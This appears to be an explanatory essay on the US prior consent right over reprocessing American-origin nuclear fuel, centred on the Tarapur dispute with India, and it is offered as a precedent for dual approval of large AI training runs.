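# US consent over the reprocessing of American-origin nuclear fuel, as a precedent for requiring two approvals of AI training runs

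## How the American consent right works

Countries that buy nuclear fuel or reactors from the United States usually agree not to extract plutonium from the used fuel without the American government's prior approval. This American power is called a prior consent right, and it means that an industrial step inside one sovereign country requires the decisions of two governments. Early agreements included the right in varying forms, and American law has required it in every new civil nuclear agreement since 1978. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would apply a comparable rule to the largest training runs (the computations that produce AI models), requiring approval from both a national authority and an international body. The nuclear rule is much older and has a record of repeated disputes between governments.

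### Spent fuel, reprocessing and plutonium

Most power reactors run on uranium that contains slightly more uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, than natural uranium does. Fuel in the common light-water reactor typically lasts one to three years, according to the nuclear analyst Charles D. Ferguson. By then, radioactive fission products, the fragments of split atoms, have built up so much that it is hard to get more energy out. Operators then remove the fuel, now called spent fuel, and replace it.

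By weight, spent fuel is still mostly the uranium that went in. *Spent fuel composition*, a page from IN2P3, the French institute for nuclear and particle physics, reports that one tonne from a pressurised water reactor contains 941 kg of uranium-238, 10 kg of the original 35 kg of uranium-235, and about 33 kg of fission products. The World Nuclear Association's *Processing of Used Nuclear Fuel*, an industry account, puts plutonium at up to 1 per cent. Fresh fuel contains no plutonium. It forms in the reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, which greatly affects how the law has to be worded.

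Reprocessing chemically separates the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel from the radioactive waste. Both materials can go back into reactors as fresh fuel, which the World Nuclear Association estimates saves up to 30 per cent of the natural uranium otherwise needed. The industry has reprocessed about 30 per cent of the roughly 400,000 tonnes of fuel that power reactors have discharged so far. Because there are ordinary commercial reasons to reprocess, a government's request to do so is not in itself evidence of a weapons programme. But as GAO (1988), the audit office of the US Congress, explained in a legal opinion on a draft agreement with Japan, plutonium can be used in weapons, unlike the low-enriched uranium in most reactors.

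For example, 30 tonnes of spent fuel containing 1 per cent plutonium holds 300 kg of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes around the world, defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg. That is roughly the amount that could be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The 30 tonnes of fuel therefore holds 37.5 significant quantities.

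Control over reprocessing applies at the last point where the material is bulky, dangerous to handle and slow to turn into a bomb. Before reprocessing, a thief or a government that wanted 8 kg of plutonium would have to divert about 800 kg of intensely radioactive fuel and then run it through a chemical plant. Afterwards, the hardest chemistry is done, and 8 kg is less than 3 per cent of a store of separated plutonium. The world's commercial plants have the capacity to reprocess about 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 20 tonnes of plutonium on the same assumption that it makes up 1 per cent of the fuel.

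### What Congress required in 1954 and in 1978

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 703*, 1954) opened civil nuclear cooperation with other countries. Section 123 required an agreement before any such cooperation could begin. The agreement did not have to address reprocessing, but the partner had to promise to maintain security safeguards, keep the material out of weapons and other military uses, and not pass it to unauthorised persons or outside its jurisdiction "except as specified in the agreement for cooperation".

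American negotiators wrote consent clauses into the agreements, but the terms varied and officials applied them loosely. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, writes that officials granted requests to move or reprocess spent fuel, submitted on a form called the MB-10, "almost as a matter of course", a phrase he takes from a 1979 law review note. Greenberg criticizes later American policy and has an interest in presenting the 1978 reform as a decisive break. But the House committee that worked on the reform made much the same complaint, about "variable controls" and "confusing provisions" in the existing agreements.

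Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which took effect on 10 March 1978, to make the terms uniform. It rewrote Section 123 so that every new civil agreement must contain nine requirements. They now stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, with exceptions for military agreements. In shortened form, and with the statute's own numbers:

1. The partner keeps safeguards (inspection and accounting) on everything the United States transfers, and on the plutonium or enriched uranium that comes of using it, for as long as the partner has it.
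2. A partner without nuclear weapons keeps IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, as a condition of further American supply.
3. The partner uses none of it for nuclear explosives, for research on them or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the return of what it transferred, and of plutonium or enriched uranium made with it, if a partner without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
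5. The partner does not transfer the material to unauthorised persons, or beyond its own jurisdiction or control, without American consent.
6. The partner guards the material adequately.
7. The partner does not reprocess, enrich or in certain cases otherwise alter the material without prior American approval.
8. The partner stores separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places that the United States has approved in advance.
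9. If the partner builds a plant with sensitive American technology, that plant and its products come under all the same requirements.

In a separate provision, Section 128, the 1978 Act also made the safeguards in (2) a condition of export licences, including those under older agreements. That rule led the United States to cut off fuel to India's Tarapur power station. Requirement (7), the consent right over reprocessing, was new to the statute in 1978.

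The promise in (7) covers material that the United States transferred, and also material "used in or produced through the use of" any transferred material or facility. American fuel in a French-built reactor therefore needs American approval before reprocessing, as does Canadian uranium that the partner has burned in a reactor from an American supplier. The plutonium that forms in either needs approval too. All of this is usually called US-obligated material. A right over only the transferred material would have been nearly worthless, because the plutonium forms later, in the reactor.

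The right still applies after a reprocessing plant has separated the plutonium. A partner may not change separated plutonium "in form or content" without a further approval, and this would cover making it into new reactor fuel. Its storage comes under (8) and its export under (5). The retransfer rule in (5) also prevents a partner from avoiding the reprocessing rule in (7) by shipping its fuel to a willing neighbour. Several countries have had no commercial reprocessing plant and have sent their spent fuel to La Hague in France or Sellafield in Britain.

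Section 123 binds the American executive, not foreign governments. The executive may not cooperate with a country until that country has given the guarantees, and the country's duty arises from the agreement it signs. Congress specified in requirement (1) that safeguards continue even if the agreement ends, for whatever reason, but it put no such words into requirement (7). Each agreement therefore has to settle in its own text whether the consent right outlives it.

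The State Department negotiates the agreements with the Energy Department's help and concurrence, and Congress then has up to 90 days in session to review them. An ordinary agreement enters into force unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The President may propose one that omits any of the nine requirements, but it enters into force only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. None of the agreements in force took that route. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer, count more than 20 bilateral agreements, plus one with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and one with the IAEA. Most run for 30 years. Exports face a second check, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, may license a shipment of fuel only if the same ban on reprocessing without American approval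 applies to it.

### How the United States approves a request

An agreement under Section 123 sets the terms, and the approvals come later. The 1978 Act calls these approvals subsequent arrangements, a category that also includes fuel supply contracts, transfers to other countries, and arrangements for storage and physical security. Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act (*42 USC 2160*) sets out the procedure. Suppose a utility in a partner country without nuclear weapons wants to reprocess the 30 tonnes in the example above at a new plant in that country, and its government asks Washington to agree.

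The Secretary of Energy makes the decision but must first obtain the concurrence of the Secretary of State, so either can block the request. The Secretary of Energy must also consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who cannot veto the request but can delay it. If any of the four thinks that the arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the State Department must write an unclassified assessment of the safeguards and peaceful-use assurances. It has 60 days to do so, and the Secretary of Energy may not conclude the arrangement during that time unless the President waives the limit.

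The Secretary of Energy then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, with a written determination that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". The approval cannot take effect until at least 15 days later.

Reprocessing also requires a second wait, before Congress. The Secretary must send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a report with the reasons for the approval, and 15 days of continuous session must pass. Weekends count towards the 15 days but long recesses do not, and the count restarts if Congress adjourns for good at the end of its final session. In an emergency, the President can reduce the wait to 15 calendar days. Section 131 gives Congress no special vote in this period, so the wait mostly provides notice and a chance for public argument. Members who object have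 to persuade the executive or pass a law, and 15 days is very little time to pass one.

For the new plant in the example, the Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that reprocessing there will not bring "a significant increase of the risk of proliferation" beyond the risk at the time of the request. GAO lists factors that a Senate committee had in mind when it reported the bill, including how firmly the country is committed to non-proliferation, whether it has a security agreement with the United States, the stability of its government, its military position and its energy resources. But Congress told the Secretaries to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning.

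The rule is less strict for older plants. If a plant had processed power-reactor fuel or been the subject of an American approval before 10 March 1978, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" conditions comparable to those for a new plant. An honest attempt that fails would seem to satisfy this wording. Greenberg quotes the House committee as wanting restraint here too, with approvals for the time being limited to cases of compelling need, such as a utility that had run out of room for its spent fuel.

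The same standards, strict or soft depending on the plant, apply when more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium, one-sixteenth of a significant quantity, is to go to a country without nuclear weapons. So when a country has its fuel reprocessed abroad, the US must decide both whether the fuel may go out and whether the plutonium may come back. Kerr and Nikitin record that the first approval under Section 131 was for a Japanese request to send spent fuel to Britain, which the Department of Energy reported to the two committees in August 1978.

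In Section 131, Congress disclaimed any intent to prohibit reprocessing "permanently or unconditionally" and promised that the United States would consider requests in a timely manner.

### Timely warning

The timely warning test is whether reprocessing will take place under conditions that assure the United States it would learn of any diversion "well in advance" of when the country could turn the material into a nuclear explosive. The test applies to countries without nuclear weapons, because a state that already has them gains little new capability from a few more kilograms of material.

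GAO drew out what this involves. Warning is timely only if the United States could respond effectively before the country finished converting the material. In symbols, if *w* is the time from the diversion until Washington learns of it, *r* the time an adequate diplomatic response takes, and *c* the time the country needs to make a device, the test is

*w* + *r* < *c*

The conversion time *c* depends on the amount, chemical form and location of the plutonium, and on the country's facilities and skilled people. Reprocessing shortens *c* because a country that holds separated plutonium no longer has to extract it from spent fuel. The inequality then holds only if detection is very quick or the country still lacks something else it would need for a bomb.

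The IAEA has a weaker goal. Greenberg, relying on congressional testimony by the law professor Gary Milhollin, describes it as timely detection, meaning that inspectors discover a diversion within the conversion time, or *w* < *c*. A plant can meet this goal and still fail the American test. If a country needed 21 days to make a device and inspectors discovered the missing plutonium on day 18 (both figures are invented), the inspectors would have met their goal, but the American government would have only three days to respond.

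It is debatable how technical the timely-warning test is. GAO thought the test had to include an assessment of conversion time, and that political facts counted only if they helped the United States foresee a diversion or affected the speed of its response. The State and Energy Departments were willing to weigh political and other factors generally. Greenberg has a good textual reply to the departments. The Secretaries already consider a country's politics and alliances when they judge the overall risk, so Congress would have had no reason to name timely warning separately if it consisted of the same factors. Still, read literally, "foremost consideration" makes timely warning the most important factor in judging risk but does not clearly forbid a Secretary who has doubts about it from approving.

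### One request at a time, or years in advance

The procedure above is case-by-case consent, in which a partner asks to reprocess or ship a particular batch of fuel and the United States decides on that batch. American officials worked this way before 1978 and through the rest of the Carter administration. In 1982 the Reagan administration announced a different approach, known as programmatic or advance consent, under which the United States approves ahead of time all reprocessing at agreed facilities on agreed conditions. New agreements with Sweden and Norway put this approach into effect in 1984. The United States agreed in advance, for 30 years, to the reprocessing of those countries' fuel at La Hague and Sellafield, but the return of the plutonium still needed separate approval.

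Case-by-case and programmatic consent both count as prior approval, because the United States consents before the reprocessing happens. They differ in what happens if the American government does nothing. Under case-by-case consent, the fuel can't be reprocessed until the government approves, so delay has the effect of a refusal, but no official has to defend it. Once a programmatic consent is in force, reprocessing goes ahead unless the government invokes a suspension clause, which lets a party halt the consent in stated circumstances. It then has to justify the suspension to an ally whose plants are already running.

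The timely-warning test is also harder to apply in advance. An official can estimate how quickly a country could build a weapon this year, but an estimate for 25 years from now, perhaps for a plant not yet built, is closer to a guess. This was one of the points in the 1988 dispute over whether the law allows advance consents at all.

Partners have had fair reasons to want approval in advance. A reprocessing plant is a long-term investment, and a utility cannot plan if it is unsure of getting permission to reprocess next year's fuel. GAO pointed to a middle course in Section 131. The two governments can write the conditions for approval into their agreement, and the United States then handles each request under those conditions on a faster track. The partner would know which conditions it had to meet, and Congress would still get notice each time.

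### Who holds each key

Of the three parties involved, only the partner country and the United States can refuse. The partner decides whether to reprocess, and the United States cannot make it do so or build or run the plant for it. The American government, as supplier, gives or withholds consent. The IAEA inspects the plant, checks the accounts of the material and reports if some of it is missing. Sections 123 and 131 give the agency no vote on whether reprocessing should take place, and its standard safeguards agreement, as Kerr and Nikitin quote it, has the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The second approval therefore comes from a foreign government with its own commercial and strategic interests, rather than from a neutral body.

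Nothing physical prevents a partner from reprocessing American-origin fuel without American approval. The spent fuel sits in the partner's storage ponds, and any reprocessing plant is on the partner's land and run by the partner's engineers. Comparing the consent right to a key is therefore a little misleading, because a bank vault with two locks will not open with only one key. The United States relies on the partner's promise, some means of finding out whether the partner has kept it, and penalties.

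### What the right does not reach, and what backs it

The right covers only US-obligated material. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* notes that a standard agreement does not prevent a country from buying reprocessing technology elsewhere or from reprocessing fuel obtained elsewhere. A country that runs a Russian reactor on Russian fuel therefore needs no US permission to reprocess that fuel, and a country that also has an American reactor needs US permission only for the fuel from the American one. Because of this gap, some specialists want a "gold standard", under which the partner gives up all enrichment and reprocessing, whatever the origin of the material.

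American law puts some indirect pressure on other suppliers. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act ends American nuclear exports to any country that agrees to transfer reprocessing equipment or technology to the control of a state without nuclear weapons, unless the United States has joined in the arrangement or the President waives the penalty. This can deter suppliers that buy from the United States but has little effect on those that don't.

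Section 129 is also the main sanction against a partner that reprocesses without consent. If the President finds that a country has "materially violated an agreement for cooperation", exports of American nuclear materials, equipment and sensitive technology to it must stop. The President decides whether to make that finding and whether to waive the cut-off on the ground that it would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger American security. Congress has 60 days in session to overturn a waiver by a joint resolution, which must become law.

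Under requirement (4) of Section 123, the United States can demand the material back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but not if it only reprocesses without permission. An individual agreement can go further. The 1987 agreement between Japan and the United States, as reproduced by GAO, allows either government to end cooperation and require the return of material if the other breaks the articles on storage, transfer or reprocessing. The two must first consult and consider the economic effects, and the government that takes material back must pay fair market value for it. In practice, the return also depends on the partner's willingness to ship the material.

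The only sanction the United States can carry out alone is to stop selling fuel. A country that depends on American fuel for next year's electricity therefore has a strong reason to wait for permission to reprocess, but a country that has found another seller, or has already received all the American fuel it expects to need, has much less to lose.

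## Tarapur: India and the United States disagree over who may decide

India depended on American fuel for its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur near Mumbai, until American law stopped the deliveries. By then India had built a reprocessing plant at the same site and wanted to extract the plutonium from the station's spent fuel. Its 1963 agreement with the United States came fifteen years before Congress made the consent right uniform, and required a joint determination instead. India could reprocess once both governments found that safeguards would work at the plant. The United States never agreed to such a finding. India argued that the Americans had no proper ground for withholding agreement, and that they would lose their say altogether if they stopped supplying fuel.

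### The bargain of 1963

The two governments signed the agreement in Washington on 8 August 1963, and it took effect on 25 October for a term of 30 years. It covered a single project, for which General Electric supplied two boiling-water reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts and the American aid agency offered a loan of up to $80 million. The US Atomic Energy Commission was to sell India the fuel. James Ramey, a member of the commission, testified that this was the first agreement under a new policy of assuring foreign operators a long-term supply (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965).

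Under Article II, the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed, up to a net 14,500 kg of uranium-235, and India agreed to run the station only on American material and on "special nuclear material produced therefrom". That phrase covers plutonium from Tarapur's own spent fuel, so the negotiators evidently expected that someone might one day separate the plutonium and reuse it in the reactors.

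*The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1971) reproduces the agreement, including Article II.E, which governs reprocessing. Under that article, any necessary reprocessing of Tarapur's material "may be performed in Indian facilities upon a joint determination of the Parties" that the safeguards in Article VI "may be effectively applied". Otherwise, India could have it done "in such other facilities as may be mutually agreed". India could not alter the fuel's form or content before it reached one of these facilities unless the two governments agreed.

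The condition required the two governments to determine only whether the arrangements in Article VI would work. Those arrangements covered design reviews, records, storage and inspectors' access, including access to chemical processing plants in India. The clause gave neither government a right to object that reprocessing was uneconomic or unwise. But the parties had to make the finding jointly, and the agreement defined the parties as the two governments. It set no deadline and named no arbitrator to make the finding if they disagreed.

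India could also avoid the clause by using Article VI.C, which let it withdraw material from the agreement if it replaced it with an equal amount of the same type, based on measurements both sides accepted. For example, India could have withdrawn 50 kg of Tarapur plutonium by submitting 50 kg from a reactor free of foreign controls. This would have left India with no more unrestricted plutonium than before, which limited the appeal of the exchange.

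### The IAEA takes over the inspections

By January 1971 the United States had sent India about 83 tonnes of uranium in fuel elements. On 27 January the two governments and the IAEA signed a trilateral agreement under which the agency took over the safeguards at Tarapur. The United States suspended its right to carry them out while the material remained under the new agreement. Section 4 left all "other rights and obligations" between the two governments unchanged. The joint determination is in Article II, separate from the article on the safeguards that the agency took over, so on the wording it stayed with India and the United States.

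India's reprocessing plant at Tarapur was called PREFRE, for Power Reactor Fuel Reprocessing Plant. In 1980 the IAEA decided that it could safeguard PREFRE and signed an agreement with India to do so, according to *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (Milhollin, 1987). Gary Milhollin, the law professor whose testimony on timely detection came up earlier, argued the American side of the dispute. By the time he wrote, PREFRE was reprocessing fuel from Canadian-built reactors in Rajasthan under IAEA inspection. India argued that if inspectors could safeguard the plutonium from Rajasthan's fuel at PREFRE, they could also safeguard the plutonium from the Tarapur reactors' fuel.

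This was a strong practical argument. The trilateral agreement required the IAEA to review the design of each new plant and determine that safeguards "can be effectively applied", which is almost the wording of Article II.E. The body with the most expertise had therefore answered the technical question. Its answer was good evidence for the parties' joint determination but could not replace it, because the IAEA was not one of those parties.

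### The 1974 test and a new condition for fuel

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, and not from Tarapur. India called the explosion peaceful and therefore consistent with its promises to both suppliers. The Tarapur agreement ruled out "atomic weapons" and "any other military purpose", so India could have made the same argument about an explosion using Tarapur's fuel. The United States asked for a firmer commitment, and later in 1974 India promised to use the fuel only for the station's needs. This excluded explosions of any kind, but it did not exclude reprocessing to make new fuel for Tarapur.

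The explosion was a main motive for the 1978 Act, which changed the terms on which India could get fuel. Under the 1963 agreement, India had to accept inspection at Tarapur and wherever Tarapur's material went. After a grace period that ended on 10 March 1980, the Act required safeguards on all of India's peaceful nuclear facilities, including those India had developed itself. Officials called this condition full-scope safeguards. India refused it, saying it would open all its facilities only when every other country, including those with nuclear weapons, did the same.

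Congress could not amend the agreement without India, but it could forbid American officials to carry it out. India had reason to complain. Article V made American exports of equipment "subject to applicable laws, regulations and licence requirements". Article II, which contained the fuel promise, had no such words, although it left the detailed terms to a separate sales contract. Under general treaty law, a government cannot use its own legislation to excuse a failure to perform. The President could waive the new condition unless Congress objected, so a breach was likely but not certain.

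### Thirty-eight tons of uranium

Fuel for Tarapur was already contentious in Washington. In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission split 2–2 over a 7-ton shipment, leaving the decision to President Carter, who approved it. The House of Representatives voted 227–181 against blocking the shipment, as the environmental group LCV recorded in *Uranium Export to India* (1978). In March 1979 the commission approved another shipment by 3–2. Two more applications, each for about a year's supply and totaling 38 tons, were still pending when the grace period ended.

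On 16 May 1980 the commission found that it could not approve either of them. The formal vote was 4–0, and the fifth commissioner, who was absent, agreed. The commissioners read 10 March as a deadline for the shipment itself, whereas the State Department thought it enough that India had applied in time and had reasonably expected delivery before that date. The commissioners also found India's assurances about the fuel inadequate. American law required a pledge that India would not reprocess without approval, and Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, pointed out that India would consider itself free to reprocess if deliveries stopped or perhaps even lapsed. This claim gave India leverage over the supply, but it had also become a reason to withhold the fuel.

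Carter overrode the commission by executive order on 19 June. That day his Deputy Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, defended the decision at hearings that the U.S. Senate published as *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). He said that if the United States refused, India would very likely consider itself free of its obligations. It might then reprocess the more than 200 tons of American fuel it already held, end the inspections, or disregard "our veto over any other use of the material". Christopher also worried about the Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier and had just agreed to sell India $1.6 billion of arms. He expected the Soviets to offer the fuel if the United States did not. He estimated that the shipments would preserve India's obligations for only "another year or two".

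Gilinsky told the senators that if the fear of losing control over the old fuel justified sending more, it would justify sending more every year until 1993. The stock would keep growing, and a government that worried about 100 bombs' worth of plutonium would later have 200 to worry about. In his written opinion he described India as holding the 200 tons "hostage". His logic was good, but his advice to stick to the Act left open how the United States would keep control of the plutonium already at Tarapur.

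Congress could stop the export only if both chambers disapproved within 60 days of session. On 10 September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 8–7 to recommend blocking it, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted the same way. The full House passed a resolution to block the export on 18 September, by 298 to 98. The Senate rejected the resolution on 24 September, by 48 to 46, after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to press reports collected in the State Department's *201. Editorial Note*. If two of the 48 had changed sides, the United States would have stopped supplying India that autumn.

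The administration had made promises to win the vote. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie wrote to Frank Church, the committee's chairman, that full-scope safeguards would apply to any future application from India. The second of the two shipments would also wait until India needed it. In a statement, the White House hoped the vote would help bring all of India's facilities under safeguards (Carter 1980, *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India*). A month later, an Indian negotiator repeated that India could not accept safeguards on all its facilities.

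### A veto without a refusal

That negotiator was Gonsalves, a senior diplomat, who met American officials on 28 October 1980. The secret record of their talks, the State Department's *207. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*, shows most clearly how the two sides understood the joint determination. India had formally raised the determination in April. Gonsalves said that India would eventually run out of room for its spent fuel and could not accept an indefinite delay. In his view, the agreement required the United States to decide.

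Thomas Pickering, an Assistant Secretary of State, answered that reprocessing raised "significant safeguards questions". He also said that the United States did not reprocess fuel from its own power reactors and would probably keep discouraging other countries from doing so. Carter had already expressed a negative view of the joint determination to Morarji Desai, an earlier Indian prime minister, and Pickering did not expect this to change. His legal position was that both governments had to act affirmatively before India could reprocess, and he said that Desai had publicly agreed. Gonsalves replied that India's legal position was the opposite.

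The agreement's wording supported the Americans on procedure and India on the grounds for a decision. A joint determination had to be made by both governments, and nothing in the agreement treated silence as assent. Under Article II.E, Pickering's safeguards questions were relevant, but the general American policy against reprocessing was not. The agreement also provided for design reviews of Indian processing plants "for the sole purpose" of determining that safeguards could work. Christopher had told the Senate that India had agreed not to reprocess "without U.S. agreement", which described the effect of the clause but left out the safeguards condition.

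Milhollin thought there was a credible safeguards objection to PREFRE. He wrote that inspectors can measure the material passing through a reprocessing plant to within 1 per cent at best, and that in practice the error can reach 10 per cent. By 1987 Tarapur's spent fuel contained about 1,300 kg of plutonium, so between 13 and 130 kg could disappear within the margin of error. Even the smaller figure exceeds the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. He also cited a 1983 press report that 6 kg was missing at PREFRE and that India had at first withheld this from the inspectors.

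Milhollin's argument about the measurement problem fits the text fairly well, because Article VI required records that would "assure the complete accountability" of the material. But the same argument would count against every reprocessing plant, and the negotiators had expected that India might use one. Their list of required records included "unaccounted-for quantities", so they can hardly have required perfect measurement. Milhollin's other arguments have less support in the clause. He relied on the timely-warning test, which Congress wrote fifteen years after the agreement, and on India's lack of a civilian need for the plutonium, which has nothing to do with whether inspectors can account for it.

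The United States therefore did better by not making the determination than it would have by refusing. American officials would have had to base a formal refusal on safeguards, and to explain why the IAEA could not inspect Tarapur's fuel at a plant that it had agreed to inspect for other fuel. Without a formal decision, they could follow their general policy without having to defend it under the agreement. India had nowhere to appeal, since the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both governments accept its jurisdiction. Waiting did the United States little harm, while India's storage ponds filled up.

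Speaking personally, Gonsalves wondered whether India should simply reprocess the fuel and present the United States with a fait accompli. Pickering warned that this would end the nuclear relationship "in an acrimonious fashion" and put enormous strain on the two countries' other dealings. Gonsalves had asked earlier in the meeting whether it might be better to set the nuclear relationship aside, so the threat to end it was already losing force.

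### French fuel on American terms

After 1980, American law barred further fuel exports to India unless the President waived the full-scope condition, which India refused to meet. Each side had a reason to avoid an open break. India needed enriched uranium, which it could not make on a large scale. The United States wanted to keep its controls over the spent fuel, and India had warned that those controls would end if supply stopped. Milhollin thought India was probably bluffing, because its legal position was weak and any other seller would have imposed stricter terms.

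In 1982 the United States found another way to supply the fuel. The United States and India waived their rights to deliver and receive American fuel, and France agreed to make the remaining deliveries, the first of which came in May 1983. By Milhollin's account, these were the only changes. France supplied the fuel "within the framework" of the 1963 agreement, so the peaceful-use promise, the safeguards and the joint determination all continued, and France agreed to follow American instructions on reprocessing. India also remained bound by its 1974 promise to use Tarapur's plutonium only for Tarapur.

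The arrangement preserved the American veto, but it was legally awkward for Washington. Milhollin described France as a delegate performing an American duty. If so, the United States was still cooperating with a country that had refused full-scope safeguards, which he thought probably violated the 1978 Act. If France was instead an independent seller, the Act was satisfied, but the American claim to control the fuel was harder to explain. The State Department maintained that it kept all its rights and was not exporting anything.

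Indians could see the same events as a US default on the fuel contract, with another country supplying the fuel instead. In *Fuel for Controversy* (1993), the journalist Shivanand Kanavi wrote that the United States had applied the 1978 Act retroactively. In his view, if the United States had simply failed to complete the contract, India could have removed the safeguards in 1983, reprocessed the fuel and used the plutonium as it wished.

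The agreement supports part of this claim. In Article VI.A, India stated that it accepted controls on the reactors because of the promise that they would run only on American fuel. If American fuel stopped coming, that reason for controlling the reactors would disappear. But the United States had already delivered the fuel that was now spent, and India had already generated electricity with it. No clause released India from its duties over such material if later deliveries failed. The negotiators worked out only one case of early termination in detail. If it resulted from a failure to agree on IAEA safeguards, India would have had to return the American material on request and would have been paid for it.

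India would have had to rely on the general rule that a serious breach by one party allows the other to suspend or end a treaty. That rule probably would not have entitled India to keep the plutonium free of all conditions. After India accepted French fuel in place of American fuel, it was also harder to argue that anyone had broken the supply promise.

Yet India's claim had already affected American policy. Christopher cited it in 1980 as a reason to send 38 tons of uranium over the regulator's objection, and the prospect of losing the controls gave the United States a reason to find a French supplier two years later. India had this influence without winning the legal argument because it held the fuel and had a plant that could reprocess it, and an American failure to deliver would have given it a public justification for reprocessing. The United States could easily stop reprocessing by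 withholding the determination, but only while it or someone acting for it kept supplying uranium.

### Whether the rights ended in 1993

Under Article X, the 1963 agreement was to remain in force "for a period of thirty (30) years". India concluded that all of its duties would end in October 1993, including the safeguards, the promise of peaceful use and the need for a joint determination. The trilateral agreement with the IAEA supported this reading, because it lasted only as long as the 1963 agreement. Even Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who compared India's position to blackmail, told the U.S. Senate in 1980 that the United States would have "no residual rights" after 1993.

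The State Department held that a peaceful-use promise is by its nature permanent. Milhollin, who made the fullest argument for this view, read the 30 years as a limit on the fuel supply only, since 30 years was also the expected life of the reactors. If the restrictions on plutonium ended then too, he argued, the results would be absurd, and the agreement would be "an option contract for weapons". Uranium that left for India in 1987 would go into the reactors in 1989, come out in 1992 and finish cooling in 1993, just as every restriction on its plutonium lapsed. By then the station would have produced about 1,800 kg of plutonium, enough for 225 bombs at 8 kg each, and India could have used all of it.

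His reading is hard to fit to the words. Article X limits the life of "This Agreement" as a whole, and Article II separately limits the fuel sales to "the period of this Agreement", so the negotiators did not need Article X to limit the sales. His argument from purpose is much stronger, at least on weapons, because the United States is very unlikely to have meant to let India make bombs from Tarapur's plutonium after waiting 30 years.

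The same argument supports a permanent joint determination less strongly than it supports permanent safeguards. India could reprocess the fuel without American approval and the agreement would still serve its main purpose, as long as the inspections and the ban on weapons continued. Congress made a similar distinction in the 1978 Act, which makes safeguards permanent but not the American right to approve reprocessing.

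American leverage was also shrinking. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a 1984 brief for the American side, warned that the United States would lose its power to suspend fuel deliveries by 1993. It urged Washington to demand assurances at once and to have France stop the fuel if India refused. Three years later Milhollin made the same case and added that a cut-off would hurt India less each year because the reactors were aging.

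The other sanctions were weak or hard to carry out. The United States could demand early repayment of the $45.8 million that India still owed on the Tarapur loan, but India could simply pay. It could also demand the fuel back if India broke the agreement. In 1980 Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, put the cost of bringing the spent fuel to America at $50 million to $100 million, and he doubted that any state would agree to store it. Milhollin added that there were too few shipping casks and that the railway from Tarapur to Bombay had limited capacity.

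### The spent fuel after the agreement expired

India did not reprocess the Tarapur fuel in the years when American officials most feared it would. Christopher confirmed in 1980 that the fuel was under safeguards and untouched, and that, as far as he knew, India had met its other obligations. The Tarapur fuel kept accumulating in storage while PREFRE reprocessed fuel from Rajasthan.

Talks in Washington in early October 1993 ended without a deal, and the 1963 agreement expired on 24 October. The French deliveries ended with it. France had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and now also wanted inspectors at all of India's facilities. Kanavi reported that India had enough enriched uranium to last until 1995, or perhaps a year longer. After that, India planned to run Tarapur on mixed-oxide fuel, which combines uranium with plutonium.

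India surprised the American negotiators by offering to continue IAEA safeguards for two months after the expiry and then to renew them annually. Milhollin had feared that India would instead use the expiry to take the plutonium out of international control. R. Chidambaram, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, argued that nothing could be more peaceful than returning Tarapur's plutonium to Tarapur under inspection. That use would have been consistent with both the 1963 agreement and the 1974 promise. But annual renewal also meant that India was offering the safeguards by choice and could withdraw them.

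In February 1994 the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported in *US lifts embargo* (1994) that the United States had "finally conceded" India's right to reprocess. Its evidence was thin. It inferred the concession from the IAEA's clearance of India's plan to use mixed-oxide fuel, and it quoted an analyst in New Delhi but no American official. The IAEA had no power to give American consent, and it could approve safeguards for such fuel without deciding whether India might make it from Tarapur's plutonium. The article also wrongly gave the length of the expired agreement as 20 years and placed the French supply after the expiry, when that supply had already ended. But Kanavi's sources in the Indian nuclear establishment had noticed a softer American tone in 1993, so Washington may have become more flexible in private.

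If there was a concession, it did not lead to reprocessing. By 2010 the American-origin fuel at Tarapur had been accumulating for nearly 40 years, according to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), a commentary on the later settlement between the two countries. India still had to build a new plant before it could reprocess the fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* recorded that India had not yet built either of the two plants the settlement covered.

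India therefore had still not reprocessed the fuel long after the date when, by its own account, it stopped needing anyone's permission. The 1963 agreement can't fully explain this, since India thought it had expired. A more likely reason is that India still needed enriched uranium from abroad. The main nuclear exporters had adopted common guidelines that required lasting safeguards on reactor fuel, and India would have found it harder to persuade any of them to sell if it had just reprocessed American fuel over American objections.

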